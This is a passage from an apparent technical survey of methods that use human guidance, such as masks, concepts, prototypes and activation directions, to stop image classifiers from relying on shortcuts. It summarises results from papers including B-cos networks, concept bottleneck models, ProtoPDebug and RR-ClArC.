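They also trained networks to tell apart two orientations of an industrial camera that differ only in small markings and gaps. An ordinary network scored close to 100% on test images that resembled its 700 training images, but about 50%, no better than guessing, on test images with a different viewpoint and background. GAIN, trained with boxes around the markings in 40 of the training images, classified every image in both test sets correctly.

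### Attention branch networks

Once training ends, GAIN is an ordinary classifier, and its map no longer affects anything. Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, designed a network that uses its map in every prediction. They split an existing network in two. The first half turns the image into a stack of feature maps g. From these, an added attention branch computes one map per class, averages each over the grid to make a prediction of its own, and combines them all into a single map M with values between 0 and 1. The second half of the network makes the final prediction from the features after multiplication by this map, in one of two ways:

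g′ = M · g or g′ = (1 + M) · g

The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropies of the branch's prediction and the final prediction, and training needs no masks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the first formula reduced the error of a 110-layer ResNet from 24.1% to 23.3%, and the second reduced it to 22.8%. On ImageNet, the second formula reduced the error of a 152-layer ResNet from 22.2% to 21.4%.

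Fukui and colleagues made the second formula their default, partly because it keeps features in dark areas of the map from shrinking to zero. This limits what a reader can learn from the map. Suppose a background cell has a feature value of 5 and a map value of 0, while a cell on the object has a feature value of 2 and a map value of 1. The first formula passes on 0 and 2, and the second passes on 5 and 4. With the default, the map can at most double one cell relative to another, so a dark area may still supply most of the evidence. The map also covers all classes at once, so it can't show which region supported which class.

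### Maps edited by people

When an attention map is used in the prediction, researchers can test its effect directly by editing the map and checking whether the prediction changes. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) manually edited the maps for 1,000 ImageNet validation images that an attention branch network had misclassified. In one image, the map highlighted a ball and the network predicted "soccer ball", but it predicted "Dalmatian" after they moved the highlight to the dog.

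Editing the attention maps corrected 16.8% of the 1,000 wrong answers, which is direct evidence that the map influences the output. This figure doesn't estimate how much editing would help in practice, because the editors knew the right labels and the sample contained no correct answers that editing could have made wrong.

Mitsuhara and colleagues then trained the network to produce such maps itself, by adding the distance between its map M and the edited map M′ to the loss:

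L = L_att + L_per + γ‖M′ − M‖₂

L_att and L_per are the classification losses of the attention branch and the final prediction, and γ scales the new term. They kept the first half of the network fixed and trained only the two later parts.

The gains varied widely. For ImageNet, 43 people edited 30,917 maps of misclassified training images from the 100 categories with the lowest accuracy. The error in those categories fell from 31.16% to 30.88%, or 14 fewer errors on 5,000 validation images. For photographs of 200 bird species, the maps came from circles people had placed on the parts they used to tell two species apart. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 37.4% for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but only from 71.7% to 72.1% for one pretrained on ImageNet. On 201 retina photographs in which a specialist had outlined disease, accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.2%.

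The human maps seem to matter most when training data are scarce, but Mitsuhara and colleagues didn't test the networks on images without a shortcut. Keeping the first half fixed also limits what their method can repair, because each cell of the feature maps still holds the same information, including whatever it draws from the background around the object.

### Masking the image instead of the features

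Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, identify two ways background information gets past an attention map. Late features already mix information from across the image before the map multiplies them, and a soft map never reaches exactly zero.

Their network, iFAM, avoids both with two stages. The first stage receives the whole image and assigns each small patch to a part of the object or to the background. The second, a vision transformer, classifies the image from the object patches alone. A transformer mixes information between patches using weights from a softmax. iFAM adds −∞ to the softmax input for every pair that includes a background patch, which makes that pair's weight exactly zero in every layer.

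Aniraj and colleagues compared masking the input with masking late features on Waterbirds, using the true outlines of the birds. Worst-group accuracy was 97.2% with the input masked and 84.0% with late features masked. iFAM, which learns its masks from class labels and assumptions about the shape of parts, reached 97.0%. But DINOv2, the network pretrained without labels that iFAM starts from, reached 95.8% after fine-tuning with no mask, so the mask added little here. The effect was clearer on ImageNet-9, a test that pastes objects onto new backgrounds. When the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for DINOv2 and 2.4 for iFAM.

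The second stage can't use the pixels of a patch it never receives, but the first stage can use them and might keep different patches depending on the background. The pattern of patches would then pass the shortcut to the second stage. Aniraj and colleagues point out that earlier systems of this kind could encode the class in the mask. They use losses that favour coherent parts that recur across images, which makes this harder but still possible. Because the parts have stable meanings, a person can also inspect them and remove one that regularly captures a spurious object, without retraining.

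### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit of the network so that the class score is a sum of contributions from individual pixels. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by weights w, and the result equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to length one, written ŵ, and multiplies by the cosine again:

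B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

When B is 1, the unit is linear. When B is 2 and x = (3, 4), the weights ŵ = (1, 0) give a product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The weights ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as x and give an output of 5, which is the length of x and the largest output possible. Training the network to score the correct class highly therefore pushes its weights to resemble patterns in that class's images.

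For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number. The unit with ŵ = (1, 0) acts on x = (3, 4) exactly like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). A layer of such units is a matrix whose entries depend on the layer's input, and the matrices for all L layers multiply into one:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) ⋯ W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

where a_j is the input to layer j. The contribution of pixel value i to class c is W(x)_ci × xᵢ, and these contributions add up exactly to the class score. In this sense the explanation is exact: it leaves out nothing that went into the sum.

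Networks with ReLUs can be rewritten in a similar way, as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, but their weights for a given image don't generally resemble anything in it. Most also contain biases, which are constants that don't belong to any pixel. *B-cosification* (2024), which describes how to convert conventional networks into B-cos networks, notes that this makes the pixel weights an incomplete explanation. B-cos networks have no biases. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues added biases to small B-cos networks. In those with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling layer, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores. B-cos networks also store each colour value r together with 1 − r, so that a black pixel, which would otherwise be zero, can contribute to the score.

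The loss in accuracy depends on the network. On ImageNet, a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 75.9%, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. With a longer training schedule, the gap was 1.4 points, and it reached 5.0 points for one newer convolutional network and 10.3 for the smallest vision transformer.

To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive contribution to each class fell on the image of that class. A uniform map would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2% with its own contributions and 57.5% with integrated gradients, while the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.9% with integrated gradients.

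An exact explanation can still be hard to read. In some of the networks, the borders of the image contributed large positive amounts to the scores of all classes, and features of the object then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The maps were accurate but showed mostly the image borders. Böhle and colleagues solved the problem by changing the training targets so that training no longer rewarded strongly negative scores for the wrong classes.

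### What an exact explanation leaves out

The contributions account for one output, using the weights W(x) that apply to that image. *SIC* (2025) states that the explanation treats W(x) as fixed, although W(x) changes with the input.

In the unit with ŵ = (1, 0), an input can lower the output even when its contribution is zero. At x = (3, 4), the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. If the second input drops to zero, x points in the same direction as ŵ, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3.

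The same can happen between regions of an image. Some normalisation layers divide features by their variation across the whole image, and a transformer's attention layers compute their mixing weights from all the image patches. The explanation treats these divisors and weights as part of W(x). A coloured patch on the skin could therefore contribute nothing to a diagnosis and still change how much the lesion contributes. To find out what the network would predict without the coloured patch, somebody has to cover it and run the network again.

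*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties. With any such method, two models from a sufficiently flexible class, including ordinary neural networks, can have identical attributions at an image but respond differently when a feature changes. Someone who sees only the attributions is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether the model is sensitive to that feature.

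The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so attributions may still be informative for networks that ordinary training produces. It also doesn't cover B-cos contributions, although the single unit above has the same gap. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then answering it directly by evaluating the model many times on altered inputs.

### ALIGN: training a classifier and a masker in turn

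ALIGN, the method from Hong and colleagues that learns its own masks, trains a classifier f and a masker M. The masker's loss is

L_mask = (f_y(x ⊙ M) − f_y(x ⊙ (1 − M)) − 1)² + λ₁‖M‖₁ + λ₂ · (differences between neighbouring mask values)

where f_y is the probability of the correct class. The first term rewards a mask that separates the evidence for the class from the rest of the image. The other terms, with weights of 10 and 1, keep the mask small and smooth.

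The classifier's loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy. One compares the classifier's Grad-CAM map with the mask. The other penalizes differences between the map of a blend of two same-class images and the blend of their individual maps. The classifier first trains alone for 200 steps, and then the two networks train alternately for another 100, with one held fixed while the other learns.

The masker has only three convolutional blocks, with filters at most three pixels wide. If each block contains one convolution and keeps the full resolution, each mask value depends on only a 5 by 5 pixel square. The masker could then respond to colour and texture but couldn't recognise an object.

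Hong and colleagues give three arguments that poor masks do harm. First, they hid the background of test images using either SAM's masks or their own. On VOC 2007, an ordinary classifier scored 80.0% with SAM's masks and 85.9% with theirs. On another dataset, LabelMe, it scored 75.1% with SAM's and 81.1% with theirs. SAM's masks evidently hid useful parts of the image more often. But a mask that hides almost nothing would also score well on this test.

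The second argument is that accuracy fell on most sets after training with SAM's masks. But the comparison network without an explanation loss still had the blending term, and its scores are identical to those of an earlier method, DRE. The evidence of harm is mixed. Compared with a plain classifier on the four sets of everyday photographs, training with SAM's masks lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on one set and 1.2 on another, and raised it by 0.2 or less on the other two.

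The third is theoretical. A good mask should cover the whole object and nothing else, because a classifier that uses the background will change its predictions when the background changes, and one that uses only part of the object loses information. The reasoning is sensible, but one of the formal bounds is false. Under this bound, if two collections of images have the same average squared label, their squared errors differ by at most four times the difference in their average predictions. Suppose every label is 0. If all predictions are 0 in one collection, and half are 1 and half are −1 in the other, the average prediction is 0 in both, but the squared error is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

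The most relevant results come from classifiers trained on one collection and tested on another. On the everyday photographs, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 pairings. Its largest gain was when trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, where it scored 96.6% and a plain classifier scored 90.0%. When trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, however, it scored 65.8%, compared with 73.4% for the plain classifier. The wildlife photographs come from four locations, so they test more directly whether a classifier depends on the background. On these, ALIGN was best in only 1 of 12 pairings and beat the plain classifier in 6, which is little evidence that its learned masks reduce reliance on the background.

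### Guarantees and incentives

A property built into a network's architecture holds for every image, whereas an explanation loss constrains the network only on its training images. But the built-in property may be narrower than its description suggests.

| Design | Guaranteed for every image | Only encouraged by training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a saliency map | Nothing | The map matches the human guidance |
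| GAIN | Nothing | Erasing the highlighted region removes the evidence for the class |
| ALIGN | Nothing | The classifier's map matches a region that is enough for the prediction |
| Attention branch network | The map rescales the features behind the prediction | The map highlights the right region |
| iFAM | The second stage receives no pixels from outside the mask | The mask covers the object and doesn't encode the background |
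| B-cos convolutional network | Pixel contributions add up to the class score | The contributions come from the right region |

B-cos vision transformers are not in the last row because they add information about each patch's position, which doesn't come from any pixel. *FaCT* (2025) extends the guarantee from pixels to the contributions of concepts inside the network.

None of these guarantees ensures that the network uses evidence a person would accept, so Mitsuhara and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues with their energy loss, added human guidance to networks with built-in maps. Guiding a built-in map has an advantage over applying a loss to a separately computed one. In a B-cos network, training can't remove the background from the contribution map without also removing the background's terms from the class score. The background can still affect the score through the weights on other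 pixels, so a test on altered images is still needed.

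## Concepts and prototypes as explanations to be corrected

An annotation mask can't separate an object's colour from its shape, as with the digits in ColorMNIST. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) demonstrated this in *Right for the Right Concept* with CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, divided into three classes. Every scene in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but has a random colour in the test images. The second class has a similar shortcut in the material of a sphere, and the third has none.

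An ordinary convolutional network scored 99.6% on the validation images but 70.3% on the test images. Stammer and colleagues then trained it with masks outlining the objects that define each class, and penalised the squared distance between these masks and the network's saliency maps. The maps highlighted the relevant objects more clearly, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. The grey cube was one of the relevant objects, so the masks included it. On a version with seven classes, the masks raised test accuracy more, from 84.5% to 89.3%.

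A shortcut can also cover the whole image. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands, and brightened some training images from a single age group. A mask for brightness has to cover the entire image, so the input-gradient penalty discourages every feature equally. A VGG-16 scored 49.8% on brightened test images both with and without this penalty. With the penalty, it scored 78.8% on normal images.

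Other methods therefore explain a prediction through named concepts, example parts from training images, or directions in the space of the network's internal values, and people correct those instead of pixels.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The idea is older than deep learning, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed how to apply it to almost any neural network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The part of the network up to that layer, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the rest, f, turns the scores into a prediction f(g(x)). To grade arthritis in a knee X-ray, for example, g scores features such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and f computes the grade from those scores.

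The joint version trains both parts together:

total loss = L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where cⱼ is the human label for concept j. This has the same form as other explanation losses, with the concept scores as the explanation and the concept labels as the target. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. The independent version trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives predicted concepts only once the model is in use.

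Koh and colleagues tested the models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The arthritis error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Arthritis error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
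| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

A user who sees a wrong concept score can replace it and let f recompute the prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this with concept values recorded by radiologists. Replacing two of the ten values reduced the arthritis error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when they replaced all ten, because it had learned from true values. In a joint model with a very small λ, the replacements slightly increased the error. Correcting a concept fixes one prediction but doesn't change the weights, so the model can make the same mistake on the next image.

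Training with concept labels can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then reassigned the backgrounds in the test images. The joint model still misclassified 48.2% of the test birds, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. They explain that many species share each attribute, so the attribute appears on many backgrounds and the background predicts it poorly. Nobody had to mark the background or know that it was a problem, but the benefit depends on choosing concepts that are less closely tied to the shortcut than the label is.

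### Information that leaks through the concepts

A concept score is a number, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose two knees have bone spurs, and g gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Both scores correctly indicate a spur, but f can use the difference to tell a severe case from a mild one. Researchers call this leakage. If the difference came from a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, the explanation would still list only bone spurs.

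Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training arthritis models with a single concept. They compared these models with an oracle, a predictor given the true value of the same concept. A model that passes on only the concept should do no better than the oracle. The table shows the range of errors when each of the ten concepts is used alone, and the error when all ten are used together.

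| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so its single unit must have carried a lot of other information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. They consider the sequential model similar to the oracle, although it did slightly better on nine of the ten concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to using graded scores instead of yes-or-no values, and reports that researchers have also found it in sequential models.

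Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for individual concepts in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in the independent model. They suggest that the saliency methods may be at fault. Another possible explanation is that Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern. A concept score can therefore be accurate and still depend on a shortcut.

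Later work measures leakage in several ways. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as any accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. Correcting a concept in a leaky model can lower accuracy, because the true value replaces the extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the label, and compares their scores. In its example, a model recognises men partly because its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

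*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the cost of concept labels as one of the main limitations of these models. Label-free models avoid this cost by using CLIP's estimates of how well an image matches each concept word, but leakage affects them too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by shuffling the concept information until it was meaningless, which should reduce accuracy to chance if nothing leaks. A label-free model leaked strongly by this test, while the paper's own model, which represents the dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage.

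Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Independent training gives f no chance to learn a hidden code in g's scores. On the bird photographs, it misclassified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for joint training.
- Minimal concept bottleneck models, from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), add a component that predicts each internal representation from its concept. A representation that holds anything else is harder to predict.
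- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may influence each other and the label.
- Extra units without labels give the network somewhere else to put information that the concepts don't cover.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists the last remedy, adding unlabelled units, as a way to reduce leakage, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats these units as a source of leakage, because f can use them to bypass the concepts. Removing the units can greatly reduce accuracy when the named concepts are incomplete. If the aim is to prevent shortcuts, the second view seems right, since nothing stops an unlabelled unit from encoding a coloured patch.

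### Correcting how a network uses its concepts

Concept labels specify whether a cube is grey, but not whether its colour should affect the class. Stammer and colleagues therefore apply an explanation loss to the second of their model's two modules. The first module converts a scene into a table, with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. The second predicts the class from this table. Integrated gradients score the importance of each table entry, and the loss penalises the difference between these scores and a second table that marks which entries should matter. A person can use the second table to mark the cube's shape as relevant and its colour as irrelevant.

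Without feedback, this network scored 81.7% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, 11 points above the ordinary network. Feedback raised its accuracy to 91.3%, and on the version with seven classes it raised accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0%. Stammer and colleagues simulated the feedback by supplying the complete rule for each class, which is far more information than a person gives by rejecting one shortcut.

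They also tried a single rule for all images, that the colour grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are the same size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Results varied by several points between runs, but the rule evidently made the classifier worse on those two classes.

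The approach depends on the first module, which Stammer and colleagues had trained on similar scenes with labelled objects. When they gave the second module perfect tables, its test accuracy was close to 100%. For skin lesions, somebody would first have to decide which properties belong in the table and label enough images to train such a module.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks don't need a list of concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers z. A prototype p is another list of the same length. Its similarity to the image is

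similarity = max over cells of log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Each class has ten prototypes, and the class score is a weighted sum of similarities. One bird, for instance, scored 6.5 for its resemblance to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker and 4.4 for its resemblance to the wing.

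Training has three stages. The first adds two terms to the classification loss. One pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the image's class, and the other pushes all the image's cells away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of its class, so people can look at the corresponding part of a real photograph. The third adjusts the weights of the similarities.

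On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above an ordinary network's to 3.5 points below it, depending on the underlying network. Training used no annotations of bird parts, so nothing prevented a prototype from representing the background. Chen, Li and colleagues remove prototypes whose closest matches come from several classes, because these usually show background. But this check would not remove a prototype of a shortcut, such as a coloured patch that appears only beside benign lesions, because its closest matches would all come from one class.

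The similarity scores show where two images match but not which features match. If a prototype shows a wing, the match may depend on its shape, its colour or the brightness of the photograph. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that noise and artefacts from JPEG compression can corrupt the scores, so the network may not treat two parts as similar even if they look alike to a person. As with class activation maps, a cell can also depend on areas of the image outside the part shown.

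### Radiologists' markings on mammograms

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, first applied ProtoPNet unchanged to masses in mammograms. Validation accuracy was high, but the prototypes matched regions with no medical relevance. Their own version, IAIA-BL, classifies the edge of a mass as sharply defined, indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards), and adds an explanation loss:

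loss = Σ over annotated images of ( Σ over own-class prototypes of ‖m ⊙ S‖ + Σ over other prototypes of ‖S‖ )

Here S is a prototype's similarity map, enlarged to the size of the image, and the mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones. A prototype of the correct class may match only inside the relevant region, and prototypes of other classes shouldn't match anywhere.

A radiologist marked the relevant parts of the edge in only 30 images, but IAIA-BL also relies on rectangles that radiologists had drawn around every mass, and its loss penalises matches outside them. The method averages the best 5% of matches instead of taking the single best one.

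The table compares results on 78 test images. The last two columns show how much of each map's most strongly highlighted area lay within the mass and within the marked parts of its edge.

| Network | AUC, type of edge | Within the mass | Within the marked edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 51% | 24% |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.947 | 45% | 21% |

The maps improved far more than the classification. With so few test images, the differences in AUC could be due to chance. Barnett and colleagues credit the averaging for the improvement over ProtoPNet. The class scores come directly from the maps, so better maps affect the predictions. But the test images came from the same hospital system as the training images and may contain the same shortcuts.

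A final layer predicts cancer from the three edge scores alone, with weights of −16 for sharply defined edges, −10 for indistinct edges and +6 for spiculated edges. Its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information than the network.

### Rejecting prototypes

Marking pixels corrects one image at a time, although a person who recognises a coloured square as irrelevant usually means every such square. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, turn that judgment into a training signal. Their method, ProtoPDebug, repeats four steps:

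1. The user sees each prototype on the training images that match it best, usually five or ten.
2. If the match looks like a shortcut, the user rejects it. The software cuts out the matching area and adds it to a list of forbidden examples, for one class or for all.
3. The user can also approve a good prototype, which adds its cut-out to a list of examples to keep.
4. The network trains further with two extra losses. One penalises the strongest match between a class's prototypes and its forbidden examples, and the other rewards matches with the examples to keep.

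Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species, adding a coloured square to the training images of three of them. With three rejected examples, one for each square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on images without squares. IAIA-BL performed worse, even with masks for every training image. Its settings may partly explain this, since Bontempelli and colleagues kept the original weight for its loss and got inconsistent results with other weights.

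In a second experiment, the shortcuts were natural backgrounds, and the backgrounds of the test images were shuffled between species. The first prototypes included branches and sky. After the user rejected the branches for one species, the network switched to a chain that also appeared in that species' photographs. The user accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, although one species did slightly worse, and the share of prototype matches that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 88%.

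The hardest test was recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where the shortcuts included text on the images and traces of how hospitals had produced them. The test X-rays came from different collections, so these shortcuts were less likely to help. Over four rounds, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still a poor result. If this is the F1 for COVID-19 cases, a classifier that labelled every test image as COVID-19 would score 0.51.

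A user can reject only what a prototype shows. If every image of a species were too bright, a prototype might still show a wing, and the user would probably approve the prototype.

### Penalising a direction inside the network

Dreyer and colleagues correct shortcuts such as brightness by finding how they appear in the network's activations, the list of numbers a(x) that represents an image x at a chosen layer. A concept activation vector is a direction h in activation space that corresponds to a concept. To find it, a developer compares the activations of images with and without the artefact, which requires no mask.

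The usual way to find h is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and use its weights, but these can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the artefact raises only the first of two activations, and the same random noise affects both. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, which gives the direction (1, −1), although adding the artefact moves the activations in the direction (1, 0). Dreyer and colleagues instead use

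h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where t is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others, and ā and t̄ are averages. In the example, this gives a multiple of (1, 0), because the second activation is unrelated to the artefact. When they added known artefacts to images and measured how the average activations of a VGG-16 changed, the cosine similarity with h was over 0.9. For directions from linear classifiers, it was below 0.6.

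Their correction method, RR-ClArC, adds this term to the loss:

L = (∇ₐf(a(x)) · h)²

This penalty works like the input-gradient penalty, but it uses a direction h instead of marked pixels. It penalises the network if a small step along h would change the output. The developer freezes the layers that produce a(x) and trains only the later ones, because h would lose its meaning if the frozen layers changed.

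The table shows a VGG-16's accuracy on images that contain the artefact. The artefacts were extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible pattern in the pixel values of skin-lesion photographs, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and collars in portraits, where they happened to predict that a person was not blond. A-ClArC, an earlier method, adds the artefact's direction to the activations during training so that the later layers learn to ignore it.

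| Artefact | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden pattern | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

The advantage over the input-gradient penalty is largest for brightness and smallest for collars, which a mask can isolate. These results are good evidence of changed behaviour, because the artefact misleads the network in these test images. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.9 points for VGG-16 but by more for other networks, including 4.6 points for an EfficientNet trained on the portraits. The correction was incomplete for the hidden pattern, where accuracy was still 17 points lower with the artefact than without it.

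RR-ClArC can target a single class. The timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a fish, but similar features are legitimate evidence for "digital clock". Correcting only the tench score preserved accuracy on clocks and related classes, while A-ClArC reduced it. Because its backward pass stops at the chosen layer, RR-ClArC's penalty increased training time by only about 20%, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty.

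The method has three main weaknesses. Someone must know about the artefact and have examples of it. If the artefact's direction overlaps with that of a useful feature, the penalty suppresses both. Like the input-gradient penalty, it can also miss a sudden step in the output.

### Human saliency in a contrastive loss

In *SAGE*, Crum and Czajka (2025) also apply guidance to internal values, but their guidance is still a map of the regions that people marked as important. They make three copies of each training image, one blurred outside those regions, one blurred inside them and one blurred everywhere. The network processes all four versions, and the loss compares their embeddings, the internal values just before the final layer.

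Let z be the embedding of the original, z₊ that of the copy with its important regions intact, and z₋ that of the copy with those regions blurred. The main term is

max(0, d(z, z₊) − d(z, z₋) + μ)

where d is the cosine distance and μ is the distance between the embeddings of the original and the fully blurred copy. The term is zero once the original is closer to z₊ than to z₋ by at least μ. A matching term does the same for the fully blurred copy, which should be closer to z₋. Two further terms require similar predictions for the original and the copy with intact important regions, and for the two copies without them. SAGE thus doesn't use a saliency map of the network at all, so training can't improve such a map without changing what the network computes.

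Crum and Czajka tested a ResNet-50 on detecting fake irises, synthetic faces and abnormal chest X-rays. They also trained it with inverted maps, which marked everything except the important regions. The table shows AUC, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Irises | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.878 | 0.487 | 0.832 |
| CYBORG | 0.886 | 0.531 | 0.840 |
| SAGE | 0.945 | 0.587 | 0.850 |
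| SAGE with inverted maps | 0.906 | 0.577 | 0.836 |

Crum and Czajka take the lower scores with inverted maps as evidence that SAGE works by directing the network to the important regions. That explains only part of the gain over no guidance, since inverted maps preserved about 40% of it on irises and 90% on faces. Much of the benefit must therefore come from training on blurred copies, whatever the maps contain.

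Blurring also limits which shortcuts SAGE can address, because it removes fine detail but hardly changes the colour of a large patch or the brightness of an image. A network could therefore rely on a coloured sticking plaster and still give similar embeddings for the original image and the copy blurred outside the lesion.

### What people have to supply

The methods require different kinds of human work, and only some depend on somebody having already identified the shortcut.

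| Method | Human guidance | Shortcut known beforehand? | Shortcuts it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels for the training images or classes | No | Those that predict a concept or leak through its score |
| Neuro-symbolic correction | Labelled objects, then rules about their properties | Only for a rule against one property | Those that affect the predicted properties |
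| IAIA-BL | Boxes on all images, detailed markings on a few | No | Those inside the marked region |
| ProtoPDebug | Decisions to reject or keep example parts | No, inspection can reveal it | Properties of a part that looks legitimate |
| RR-ClArC | Images labelled as with or without the artefact | Yes | Those without a clear direction in the chosen layer |
| SAGE | Maps of important regions | No | Those that survive blurring |

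Rejecting a prototype takes the least work, but a person must recognise the shortcut from a few image parts. For shortcuts that cover the whole image, RR-ClArC has the strongest evidence. Its guidance also takes little work to produce if the developer can add the artefact to clean images, as Dreyer and colleagues did for three of their four artefacts.

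## Collecting human guidance: masks, gaze, interactive feedback and text

Ross and colleagues could mark every decoy square automatically because they had added the squares themselves. With real photographs, somebody has to notice the shortcut, decide what the network should rely on instead, and record that decision in a form that can be used for training. People can record it by marking pixels, correcting a saliency map, reading an image while an eye tracker follows their gaze, or writing a sentence. These forms of guidance differ in how much work they take and what they can express.

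### Correcting explanations in a loop

A developer who draws masks before training must already know about the shortcut. In explanatory interactive learning, people can discover it while the classifier trains. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced this approach with a method called CAIPI. It extends active learning, in which software picks unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. CAIPI repeats five steps:

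1. The software picks an image, usually one about which the classifier is unsure.
2. The classifier predicts a label.
3. An explanation method called LIME tests how the prediction changes when parts of the image are missing, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The parts with non-zero weights form the explanation.
4. A person checks the label and the explanation. If the label is wrong, they supply the right one. If the label is right but the explanation contains an irrelevant part, they mark that part.
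5. The software adds the answer to the training data, and the classifier trains again.

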